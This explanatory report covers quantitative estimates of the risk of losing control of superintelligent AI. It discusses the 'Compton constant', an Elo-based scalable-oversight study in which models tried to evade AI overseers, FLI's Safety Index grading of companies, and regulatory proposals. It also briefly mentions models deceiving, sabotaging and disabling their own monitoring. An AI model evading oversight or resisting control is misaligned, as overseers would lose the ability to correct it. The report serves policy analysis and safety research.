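For many of the skills that make AI valuable, nobody knows how to write a specification. No formal statement captures what makes a good translation of a novel, for example, so an AI cannot vericode a translator as it can an adder. Networks learned to translate from examples, and the plan would need to extract that skill from them, but extraction has barely progressed beyond toy networks.

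Engineers could try to avoid the problem by using the network itself as the specification and proving that a program always gives the same answers. But the program would then copy the network's faults. Goworek and colleagues saw this on a small scale when their AI models translated some networks that played Breakout badly into programs that played just as badly, matching the networks in every position tested. A readable copy of a dangerous AI would be easier to study than the original, but its makers would still have to write a separate safety rule and prove that the copy obeyed it.

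Yao expects automated proof to help cybersecurity first, by ruling out whole classes of flaws in existing software, and places verifying AI systems themselves "at a longer horizon".

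## What is the Compton constant, and can it be calculated?

The Compton constant is Max Tegmark's name for the probability that humanity loses control of a superintelligent AI. He and three of his students at MIT introduced the term in April 2025, near the end of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), a technical paper on how weaker AI systems might supervise stronger ones. The probability would depend on the AI and on the safeguards around it, so it is not a constant like the speed of light.

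The number applies to a single occasion, such as one attempt to bring one new system under control. Suppose such attempts happen every τ years, and each has the same probability p of failing permanently. The chance that people are still in control after t years is then

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ).

(Engels and colleagues printed this formula with a stray minus sign in the exponent.) With one attempt a year and a p of 1 per cent, the chance of still being in control falls to a half after 69 years. If p is 10 per cent, it takes less than seven years. Russell's limit of one in a hundred million is a yearly risk, so comparing a Compton constant with it also requires knowing how many attempts companies will make each year.

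The following month, Tegmark said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) that the companies "have to calculate the percentage." He thought a consensus figure from several companies would create the "political will" for global safety rules. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reported that he wanted the companies to agree on a standardised approach. That seems to be a paraphrase, but companies could hardly reach a meaningful consensus if each calculated something different.

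### The fear of burning the sky

The Compton constant is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could ignite the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy caused enough further collisions, the reaction might spread around the Earth. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to tell his superior, Compton, a Nobel laureate who directed the project's Chicago laboratory from 1942 to 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum.

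Hans Bethe, who later ran the project's theoretical division, did a quick calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". In an interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Emil Konopinski then studied the problem in much more detail at Los Alamos. The analysis compared the energy burning nitrogen would release with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, so any such fire should go out. This gave the physicists a safety margin but not a probability.

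Bethe said the thought never crossed his mind at the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, on 16 July 1945. He was worried that a part he had helped design would fail. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Harvard's *Now I have become death, the destroyer of the worlds* (2025) recounts that when another physicist, Emilio Segrè, saw the flash, he briefly wondered whether the world was ending.

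### Three in a million, or one in three million?

The famous number appeared 14 years later, when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for the magazine *The American Weekly*. Later writers disagree about what she reported.

- Horgan and The Guardian have Compton approving the test after calculating the odds of disaster as "slightly less" than one in three million.
- Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* has him deciding that the project should go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million.
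- Engels and colleagues give the estimate as less than three in 100,000, and call the story apocryphal.

The largest of these figures is 90 times the smallest. Buck probably reported three in a million as a limit for going ahead. "Slightly less" makes sense if a calculation had come in just under a limit, but it is a strange way to describe odds calculated from scratch.

Compton may not have meant either. When the story resurfaced in the 1970s, Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" him and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. Tegmark may therefore have named his probability after a figure that nobody ever calculated.

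The real episode is still a useful precedent, but more for the proofs that Tegmark and Omohundro want than for a percentage. The physicists argued from well-tested laws that a catastrophe could not happen. They could do this because nitrogen behaves the same way every time and cannot act strategically. Even so, the method was fallible. In 1954 American physicists underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb by a factor of two and a half because they wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would hardly react.

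### A formula from chess

To estimate the chance of losing control of an AI, Engels and colleagues borrowed the Elo rating system from chess. Each player has a rating, and only the gap between two ratings matters. The weaker side wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)).

If the gap is 400 points, 10^(400/400) is 10, and the weaker side wins one time in 11, or about 9 per cent of the time. It wins 24 per cent of the time when the gap is 200 points, and 1 per cent when the gap is 800. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker side by ten.

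Engels and colleagues set AI models against one another on four artificial tasks, with one model trying to evade oversight and another trying to prevent this. They used the results to give each model one rating as an overseer and another as an evader, then looked at how both ratings rose with the model's general ability.

Engels and colleagues assessed a plan in which people trust a weak AI to oversee a slightly stronger one, then trust that one to oversee the next, and so on up to a superintelligence. Every step has to work, so the plan's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The researchers estimated that the plan would succeed between 9.4 and 51.7 per cent of the time for an AI 400 points above the first overseer, depending on the task, and less often for a stronger one.

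Adding more steps does not always help. If two sides of equal ability have even odds, a single overseer facing a gap of 400 points succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Splitting that gap into two steps of 200 points gives each step a 24 per cent chance of success, so both succeed only 6 per cent of the time. A chain is useful when the overseer has a built-in advantage, as a prison guard has over an equally clever prisoner.

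The size of that advantage largely determines the answer. The table below applies the formula to some invented cases in which both sides improve equally with general ability and people choose the best number of equal steps.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | Chance of failure, AI 400 points stronger | Chance of failure, AI 1,000 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 99.7% |
| 400 points | 42% | 75% |
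| 800 points | 6% | 14% |

### Where does 90 per cent come from?

The Guardian reported that Tegmark had done calculations like Compton's and found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, but it did not specify the calculation. The figure matches the formula's result for a 400-point gap with no advantage on either side. It also matches the worst of the four tasks at that gap, where oversight failed 90.6 per cent of the time. On the best task oversight failed 48 per cent of the time, and that figure would have been equally justified as a headline.

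Tegmark has since described the result differently. In a late 2025 debate, published in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he said that control failed 92 per cent of the time in "our most optimistic scenario". That figure does not fit the published range for a 400-point gap, though he may have had a larger gap in mind. His own estimate of the chance of losing control was "over 90%" if there continues to be "nothing like the FDA for AI". He would presumably give a lower figure if the regulator he wants existed.

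Several other assumptions lie behind any figure of this kind.

First, nobody knows how many points would separate a superintelligence from its overseers. An online summary of the research, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, puts the chance that oversight succeeds near zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points. But the models it lists were all within 300 points of one another, so even the estimate for 400 points is an extrapolation.

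The ratings are also doubtful. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers, and they admit that this measure is imperfect. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 411*, described evidence that big companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best score.

The evading models were also following instructions to evade, so the results don't measure how likely a superintelligence is to resist oversight in the first place. Engels and colleagues warn, however, that a model trained to deceive might do it better than one that was only asked to. They tested single steps and multiplied the results, which is correct only if the steps are independent, and they assumed that nothing else would stop an AI that got past its overseers.

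Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a much more hopeful conclusion from the same research. He thought it showed that oversight "has a chance of working", as long as people limit how many actions the smarter system can take and keep its overseers from falling too far behind. A company can control both. If it moves more slowly, the gap is smaller and so is the Compton constant. Engels and colleagues leave open whether such oversight will work in practice.

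### Other ways to get a number

**Asking experts** is the easiest method. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the typical "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting other events, gave 0.38 per cent. The answers also depend on the wording. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 about extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent for all future advances in AI, but 10 per cent among those asked only about AI that people could not control, even though the second danger is part of the first and so cannot be more likely.

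**Reference classes** are groups of similar past cases. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who debated Tegmark, compared AI to iron, oil, electricity and computers. People used each to make more of it or to improve it, and none ran out of control. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to engineering methods, if 20 technologies had not run out of control, the chance that the next one would is one in 22, or about 5 per cent. Tegmark compares superintelligence to a new species more capable than humans in every way, which makes the outlook far worse, and past cases cannot show which comparison is right.

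Fault trees and similar methods break the disaster into steps, as nuclear engineers do. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided an AI catastrophe into six steps, including that people can build the necessary systems, that it is hard to give them the right goals, and that they gain enough power to push humanity aside. Multiplying his probabilities for each step gave about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10 per cent. Reviewers who made their own estimates got totals from below one in a million to more than three in four. Totals can vary widely because differences at each step compound. Six steps at 90 per cent each give 53 per cent, while six at 50 per cent each give under 2 per cent. Comparing the estimates for each step does at least show where people disagree.

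*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) takes a different approach, using an economic growth model to study a race between AI capabilities and the ability to oversee them. In one example, developers devote an ever larger share of their effort to oversight and capabilities never explode, but oversight still falls behind because research on it gets harder too quickly. The result depends on how fast that research gets harder, which the paper recommends measuring. The model does not produce a probability of losing control. It measures safety by the ratio between oversight and capabilities, which the paper calls "a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment".

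### Is a bad number better than none?

When asked in the debate for his probability of doom, Ball said 0.01 per cent. He later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot because he does not consider the concept serious. Tegmark's figure was about 9,000 times higher. When two well-informed people differ by that much, it is reasonable to suspect that their percentages express attitudes.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a more basic objection. Risk analysts often calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. Benthall argues that "AI" is too vague to be a hazard, and asks what outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction.

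The Compton constant is more specific because it refers to both a type of AI and an outcome, but the outcome still needs a definition. If the Hugging Face break-in counts as losing control, as Aguirre's loose use of the phrase suggests, the probability is already 100 per cent for systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Loss of control has never happened if the term covers only a permanent defeat. Companies would have to agree on a definition before they could compare their percentages.

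The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement. Ball argued in the debate that OpenAI or Anthropic would not release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. That is an estimate of the risk in words, and it is harder to challenge than a figure with stated assumptions. A company that releases a powerful system has also judged the danger small enough, even if nobody there has said how small.

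Rough numbers can also be useful to people who do not trust them. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says he is "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular view of the risk. But he points out that reducing it by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average, which is a good reason to work on the problem.

This reply justifies writing down a judgement, but the judgement is still not a measurement, and a regulator would be wrong to treat 90 per cent or 0.01 per cent as a test result. The disagreement hardly matters, however, when deciding whether superintelligence meets Russell's limit. Ball's figure covers ten years, so it works out at about one in 100,000 a year, which is still 1,000 times the limit. If even a sceptic's guess is too high, enforcing the limit would in effect ban superintelligence until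 someone found much better evidence of safety.

### Has anyone published one?

As of early December 2026, no AI company or government appears to have published a calculated probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI. The figures in circulation are individuals' opinions, including those of some company leaders. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He was giving his own view, and extinction is a narrower outcome than loss of control.

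The companies could do part of the calculation now. Engels and colleagues say a realistic estimate requires knowing how quickly overseers and the systems they oversee improve under the safety methods that developers plan to use. A company could measure this on its own unreleased models, which outsiders mostly cannot do.

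## How does the AI Safety Index grade quantitative safety?

When FLI compiles its AI Safety Index, it looks for published estimates of the risk of losing control of AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff searched nine companies' public documents for a "quantitative safety plan", meaning a numerical limit on the risk that the company will fail to control its AI or to give it the right goals. They found none. Anthropic still got the highest grade, a C+, because the missing number affects only a small part of the overall grade.

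### How a company gets its grade

FLI's staff first collect evidence, mostly from what the companies publish. They read safety policies, research papers, interviews with company leaders and technical reports on new models, and add outside test results and news reports. They also send each company a survey about things companies seldom disclose, such as how employees can report dangers. The 2026 survey had 35 questions, and five of the nine companies answered it. The staff sort the evidence under 37 indicators, which they group into six domains.

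A panel of outside experts then reads the evidence. In 2026, seven experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew well, using a written scale from A to F. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not tell them how much each indicator should count, so one reviewer might base a grade mainly on a company's plans and another on its research. FLI averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

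An A is worth 4 points, a B 3 points, and so on down to 0 for an F; a plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. FLI rounds down when it turns an average back into a letter. In 2024 Anthropic averaged 2.67 for risk assessment and received a C+ (2.3), although it was 0.03 short of a B- (2.7).

Rounding to letter grades can make a tiny change look like a real decline. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, and its grade fell from C+ to C (FLI's 2026 report gives a C in its tables but a C+ in its text). One reviewer could have roughly closed that 0.03-point gap by raising OpenAI's grade in a single domain by one letter, even if all seven reviewers had graded that domain.

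### Where numbers count

Numbers matter mainly in two domains. Existential Safety is about how well a company has prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It has four indicators:

- *Existential Safety Strategy* is about whether the company has published a credible, detailed plan for keeping such AI under control.
- *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* is about whether it watches for misbehaviour by the AI that its own staff use. OpenAI, for example, has an AI model review the work of its internal coding agents.
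- *Technical AI Safety Research* is about how much relevant work it publishes. FLI counted 46 publications by Anthropic since 2023, 40 by Google DeepMind and 28 by OpenAI, but none by xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.
- *Supporting External Safety Research* is about whether it gives outside researchers money, mentoring or access to its models.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) looks for a numerical limit on risk under the Index's strategy indicator. It wants companies to have research plans that are "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems", where alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Its table of evidence has a column for "quantitative bounds on control/alignment failure risk". Such a bound would be a quantitative safety guarantee, or at least the central part of one. The entry for every company is "No public-facing quantitative safety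 plan found."

This is a weaker demand than some of FLI's allies make. FLI doesn't specify how low the limit must be, what period it should cover or how a company should justify it. A company that published a well-supported limit of one in ten would presumably fill the column, though Russell has asked for one in a hundred million a year. The grading scale is also lenient, and no grade requires a mathematical proof. An A requires "quantitative safeguards", but a company could earn a B without publishing any number, because a B requires only a strong strategy that is likely to prevent a catastrophe.

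The other domain is Safety Frameworks, the documents in which companies set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. One of the domain's four indicators is whether a company has set "concrete, measurable thresholds" for acting.

Setting quantitative thresholds does not guarantee a good grade. By FLI's account, xAI has set them for a few critical risks, yet it received a D. The reviewers reasonably objected that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published framework, were graded only one step lower than xAI. Anthropic, which describes its levels of loss-of-control risk in words, received a B-.

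### How the criterion changed

FLI published the first Index on 11 December 2024, according to its press release *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures* (2024), but its website lists that edition under November. The domain was then called Existential Safety Strategy. Its indicators were a company's strategy for control and alignment, goals for AI capabilities, safety research and support for outside researchers.

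The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) already required a detailed understanding of the risks, including their likelihoods, for an A in risk assessment. One reviewer, commenting on Anthropic's strategy, wanted a move toward "logical or quantitative guarantees of safety".

In July 2025 FLI cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, shortened the domain's name to Existential Safety, and replaced capability goals with internal monitoring. Its main advice was that each company publish a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling the AI it hoped to build. One reviewer wrote that none of the companies had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan".

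FLI kept the same four indicators in December 2025 and July 2026. It was more explicit about numbers in the December edition, complaining in the full report (reposted on a Chinese website as *FLI AI安全指数*) that company leaders now spoke more openly about existential risks but had not turned their words into "quantitative safety plans". FLI also told the companies either to present a credible plan for controlling superintelligence or to say clearly that they did not intend to build it.

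The grades for existential safety have hardly improved. The December 2025 column below comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | D- | F | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | F | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F | F |
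| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F |

No company has ever scored above a D+, which Anthropic already had in the first edition. The largest change is OpenAI's rise from an F to a D+ within a year. Some of that rise may reflect a change in graders, since three of the seven reviewers in July 2026 had not been on the panel a year earlier. OpenAI did not earn its D+ by producing a number; FLI explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score above the rest only because they have done more research and given more support to outsiders.

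The table in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) two-page summary shows Anthropic and OpenAI with the highest existential safety grade in 2026, a D+. The full report also gives the D+ in three tables, so that is the grade to use. However, FLI's web page, full report and summary all state that "No company exceeds C-" in existential safety, which is literally true but confusing, because no company received a C-. FLI may have meant that scores are rounded down, so a D+ can represent any score up to just below a C-, or the sentence may have survived from an earlier draft.

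### What would an F cost?

The 2026 edition still gives all six domains equal weight. FLI calculates the overall grade by "averaging the domain-level scores", and in July 2025 it called the result an "unweighted average". The more detailed scores FLI published in 2024 confirm the equal weighting, because Anthropic's six domain scores that year average 2.13, exactly its overall score.

Anthropic's grades in July 2026 were as follows.

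| Domain | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance & Accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

These add up to 15.3 points, an average of 2.55. The published score is 2.66, and the difference comes from rounding down the domain grades.

If Anthropic had received zero for existential safety, the average of the rounded grades would be 14.0/6, or about 2.33. Starting from the published score gives a slightly higher result. A D+ represents a score between 1.3 and 1.7, so replacing it with zero would lower the overall score by between 0.22 and 0.28 points, to about 2.4. Anthropic would still have a C+ and rank first, ahead of OpenAI.

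Even a perfect plan for existential safety, which covers the problem FLI fears most, would raise Anthropic's overall grade by only two steps, from C+ to B. An A in that category would bring its overall score to between 3.0 and 3.1.

The strategy indicator counts for even less. If a reviewer weighted the four existential safety indicators equally, a company's strategy would determine about 4 per cent of its overall grade, and the quantitative limit is only part of that strategy. Information Sharing counts for as much as Existential Safety, and Anthropic gained about two and a half times as many points from Information Sharing.

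Equal weights are defensible in a general report card, because people also care about present harms, such as chatbots that encourage suicide, and any other weights would be open to dispute. But regulators in the industries that FLI admires don't average scores this way. An airliner whose wings fail a strength test can't be certified on the basis of good paperwork. For readers concerned about loss of control, the existential safety grade is the relevant one, rather than the overall grade.

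### From words to numbers

In 2026 FLI advised Anthropic to "Replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative and risk-tied ones", much as it had the previous December. It told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable and link them to levels of risk. It also wanted outsiders to be able to enforce OpenAI's thresholds, and OpenAI to commit to notifying the authorities whenever a model crossed one. FLI told the four companies without a safety framework to publish one.

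Anthropic's approach to loss of control is an example of what FLI wants to change. The company places a model in one of two tiers based on how independently it can act, how skilled it is at deception and how likely it is to take unauthorised actions, and two experts could disagree about which tier the same model belongs in.

A measurable threshold would leave less room for argument. A company might promise extra safeguards for any model that completes more than half of a fixed set of sabotage tasks. A risk threshold would go further and limit the probability of harm, perhaps to a one in 10,000 chance per year that the model disables its own monitoring. (Both examples are invented.) To use a risk threshold, the company would have to explain how a test score translates into a probability of harm. A reviewer complained in July 2025 that the reasoning linking a company's tests to the risk was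 "usually absent".

FLI lists its 2026 advice among changes that need "relatively modest effort". Writing down a threshold fits that description, but showing that a powerful model stays below it is much harder, and one of FLI's reviewers doubts that present methods can do so.

Russell made this argument when the first Index came out, telling the Future of Life Institute that "none of the current activity provides any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety." He did not think such guarantees were possible for "giant black boxes" trained on vast amounts of data, and he expected the problem to get harder as the systems grew. He said the current direction of the technology might therefore be "a dead end".

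If Russell is right, a company that builds large neural networks cannot earn an A for existential safety by trying harder. It would have to build something else, such as the verified software that Tegmark and Omohundro propose. In the meantime, it could aim for a B, which requires no number, but no company has come near that grade.

The 2026 reviewers were just as doubtful about the companies' favourite methods. One objected to relying mainly on interpretability because it would catch most problems but not all, and because "detection is not prevention". Another dismissed chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning, as untrustworthy. The first objection resembles the advocates' complaint about testing. A company could reply that several imperfect methods may be good enough together if they are unlikely to fail at the same time.

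### Can a campaign group mark the companies' work?

FLI campaigns for binding laws on the companies it grades, and low grades help its case. Tegmark used the July 2025 results to argue that self-regulation "simply isn't working". In its 2026 summary, FLI says the Index is for "creating reputational pressure". Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum in 2024 that the purpose "is not to shame anybody", as quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, but reputational pressure works only if a bad grade is embarrassing.

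The campaign also affects the criteria. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which FLI organised. A company that thinks it can build superintelligence safely has a reason not to sign, however careful it is. Another indicator is whether the company answered FLI's survey. Both belong to the Information Sharing domain. If a reviewer gave that domain's ten indicators equal weight, these two would determine about 3 per cent of the overall grade, almost as much as the company's whole strategy for existential safety.

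Some of the reviewers also share FLI's views. Russell is one of FLI's closest allies. David Krueger of the University of Montreal initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk and called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" in a comment published with the 2026 grades. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Others have different backgrounds. Robert Trager directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford and regularly advises both industry and governments, and Yi Zeng heads a safety institute in Beijing.

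FLI's safeguards include selecting reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. For the first edition, it favoured academics over people from industry. It applies the same search rules to every company, has reviewers use a fixed scale instead of ranking the companies, and publishes the evidence with links so others can check it. It also invites corrections.

These precautions exclude people who would profit from a company's good grade, but not people who already believe that the whole industry is reckless. FLI keeps individual grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the campaigners on the panel grade more harshly than the others. FLI could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

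FLI's summaries also deserve some caution. Its key findings for 2026 report that "panelists" judged the efforts of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to be "entirely inadequate". In the detailed discussion, those words come from one reviewer, who called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate" and was writing only about that company. Other reviewers may have agreed, but the summary is harsher and covers three more companies.

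None of this much weakens FLI's finding that none of the nine companies has published a quantitative limit on risk. A reviewer's sympathies can influence the choice between a D and a C, but any company that had published such a limit could disprove the finding by pointing to it.

### Safety or disclosure?

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers base the grades largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures. A secretive company may therefore score lower than a careless one that publishes a lot. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends using the scores to compare how companies govern themselves, since they do not certify how safely a model performs.

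FLI admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It leaves out some important precautions, such as spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, told FLI that it had an internal strategy for existential risk but had not made it public. Z.ai received an F, although the reviewers had no way of knowing whether the strategy was good.

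In July 2025 FLI also acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric". The method gives companies credit for regulating themselves and sharing information, but these matter less in China, where the government already had rules for generative AI. FLI now gives reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation along with the evidence for each domain.

Even the available evidence can be ambiguous. In 2024 reviewers criticised Meta for releasing the numbers that make up its models, because anyone could then remove the safeguards. In 2026 FLI listed the same practice by DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral as support for outside researchers. Both points are accurate, and FLI leaves each reviewer to decide which matters more.

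FLI relies mainly on a survey to fill in missing information. The first survey had 85 questions. Only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantive answers, and OpenAI declined to take part. After FLI shortened it, five companies replied in December 2025, which Cumming called a "win for transparency". Five companies also replied in July 2026, this time including Meta but not xAI. FLI advises readers to treat the Index as "one input among many".

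The complaint about disclosure is weaker for quantitative limits. A company can protect its models well without telling anyone how, but it cannot reassure the public with a probability that no outsider has examined. If any of the nine companies has privately calculated such a limit, it could publish the calculation so that others could check it for mistakes.

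## What have the advocates asked governments to require?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and its allies have mostly asked lawmakers to require audits, tests and licences. They have rarely asked for a mathematical proof or a numerical limit on risk, although Tegmark, Russell and Aguirre have each argued that powerful AI needs one or the other. Aguirre comes closest in a March 2025 essay that proposes risk limits for the more capable systems and a ban on any system that uses more than a set amount of computing power.

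### The requests of 2023

*Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published three weeks after its open letter called for a pause, set out what governments could do in the meantime. FLI wanted companies to wait until they could ensure that their systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but it asked governments to require less. Before releasing a powerful general-purpose system, a developer would need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. To get one, it would have to demonstrate that it had taken "appropriate measures" against the risks and disclose any remaining risks judged tolerable. FLI did not say who would decide which risks were tolerable or how large they could be.

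Companies would also have to complete a risk assessment before using large amounts of computing power. If a certified system still did harm, its developer would be strictly liable, meaning the developer would have to pay even if it had been careful.

That July, in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) put the burden on companies more bluntly, saying that a provider must show that its system meets specified safety criteria before selling it, and "If that's not possible, so be it." But he told the senators that nobody knew how to write the most important criterion, a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence.

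Russell instead proposed some basic rules. An AI system must not copy itself, break into other computers, defame real people or help anyone make biological weapons, and it must have an off switch that demonstrably works. If a system broke a rule, its provider would have to withdraw it from the market immediately and might also have to pay a fine. Russell said in the same testimony that ChatGPT had falsely accused an American law professor of sexual harassment, so a literal reading of the defamation rule would have required OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT.

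Russell expected researchers to develop provably safe AI eventually, and said governments could then require it. He suggested that computers might one day refuse to run any program that came without a proof of its safety, much as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed two months later.

Tegmark (2023) used the word "proof" in its legal sense in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, his October statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum. Under his proposal, the developer of a highly capable general-purpose system would have to prove that the system was suitable for release. Independent auditors would examine the developer's safety plans before training, then check before release that the expected benefits outweighed the risks. Tegmark described the systems he wanted as "provably safe and controllable", but did not ask senators to require a formal proof or a numerical limit. Weeks earlier, he and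 Omohundro had called mathematical proof the only path to controllable AGI.

He was stricter about superintelligence, arguing that nobody should get a licence to develop "uncontrollable AI" until people could be "absolutely certain" of keeping it in check. But he had defined uncontrollable AI as a system that humans cannot effectively control, so nobody could ever meet the condition.

### Aguirre's five tiers

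Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the most acute dangers come from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks without much human supervision, strong generality if it can do a wide range of things it wasn't specifically trained to do, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. He rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality.

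He wrote in a personal capacity but called his views compatible with FLI's official position. Russell endorses the essay on the *Keep the Future Human* website.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, plus independent audits |
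| RT-3 | Strong in all three | A national authority's approval of the safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing that limit, plus requirements such as controllability, alignment with human values and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Ban | Ban |

Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability together with "a reason to believe that number". By that definition RT-2 and RT-3 are quantitative safety guarantees, but he never says what the authorised level of risk should be. In the main text he asks developers of the most capable systems for quantitative guarantees before development, but his table requires only an approved plan at that stage. The timing matters because, as he says, a company that has already built a dangerous system will be tempted to use it, and someone may steal it.

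Suppose a company makes AI for chemists. Its first product predicts the properties of molecules as well as an expert can, and does nothing else. That puts it in RT-1, so the company can train it without anyone's permission, though it might need a safety case before release.

Next, the company uses 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train a general model that answers questions at expert level in every science. This model is in RT-2, so the company must register before training and show before release that the risk is below the authorised level. Suppose that level is one in 10,000 a year, and the main danger is that someone will use the model to make poison gas. If 100 people a year try, the safeguards fail for one in 100 of them, and one in 1,000 of those succeeds, the chance that someone makes the gas is about one in 1,000 a year. The company has to make its safeguards ten times better before it can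 release the model.

The company then connects the model to laboratory robots so that it can run experiments for days by itself. The model is now strong in all three properties and moves up to RT-3. The company has to estimate how likely the model is to resist control, and nobody knows how to calculate that. The model may have belonged in RT-3 from the start, because Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone can easily make it so, and turning a chatbot into an agent may take only a little extra software.

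A successor trained with ten times as much computing power would fall into RT-4 regardless of any safety case. The company could not avoid the limit by training a small model on a larger one's answers, because Aguirre counts the computing power used to train the larger model toward the small model's total.

### Liability and limits on computing

Aguirre wants lawmakers to change liability law first, because AI may advance too quickly to wait for a new regulator. Companies that build or run a system strong in all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm it causes, and a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a company to stop.

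Under Aguirre's proposal, a developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be safe. As a guarantee, he would accept a proof or a risk analysis showing that the expected harm was negligible. He also suggests that an international agency could raise the computing limit if provable safety guarantees made this safe. A proof would therefore help a developer, but his rules do not require one.

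The limits on computing power are a backstop. Aguirre roughly estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform about 10²⁰ operations a second. Large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. This is a version of the token scheme that Tegmark and Omohundro credited to him. Aguirre admits that computing power is a crude stand-in for risk, but regulators can measure it.

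A developer could also escape strict liability by showing, with credible estimates, that it had used less than some fraction of the permitted computing power, at most a tenth. This leaves a gap if AI systems come to need less computing. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If powerful AI followed that trend, a system that needed 10²⁷ operations in March 2025 would need a tenth as many about two and a half years later. Its developer might then escape strict liability however dangerous the system was. Aguirre expects that regulators may have to lower the limits over time, but they would have to do so quickly.

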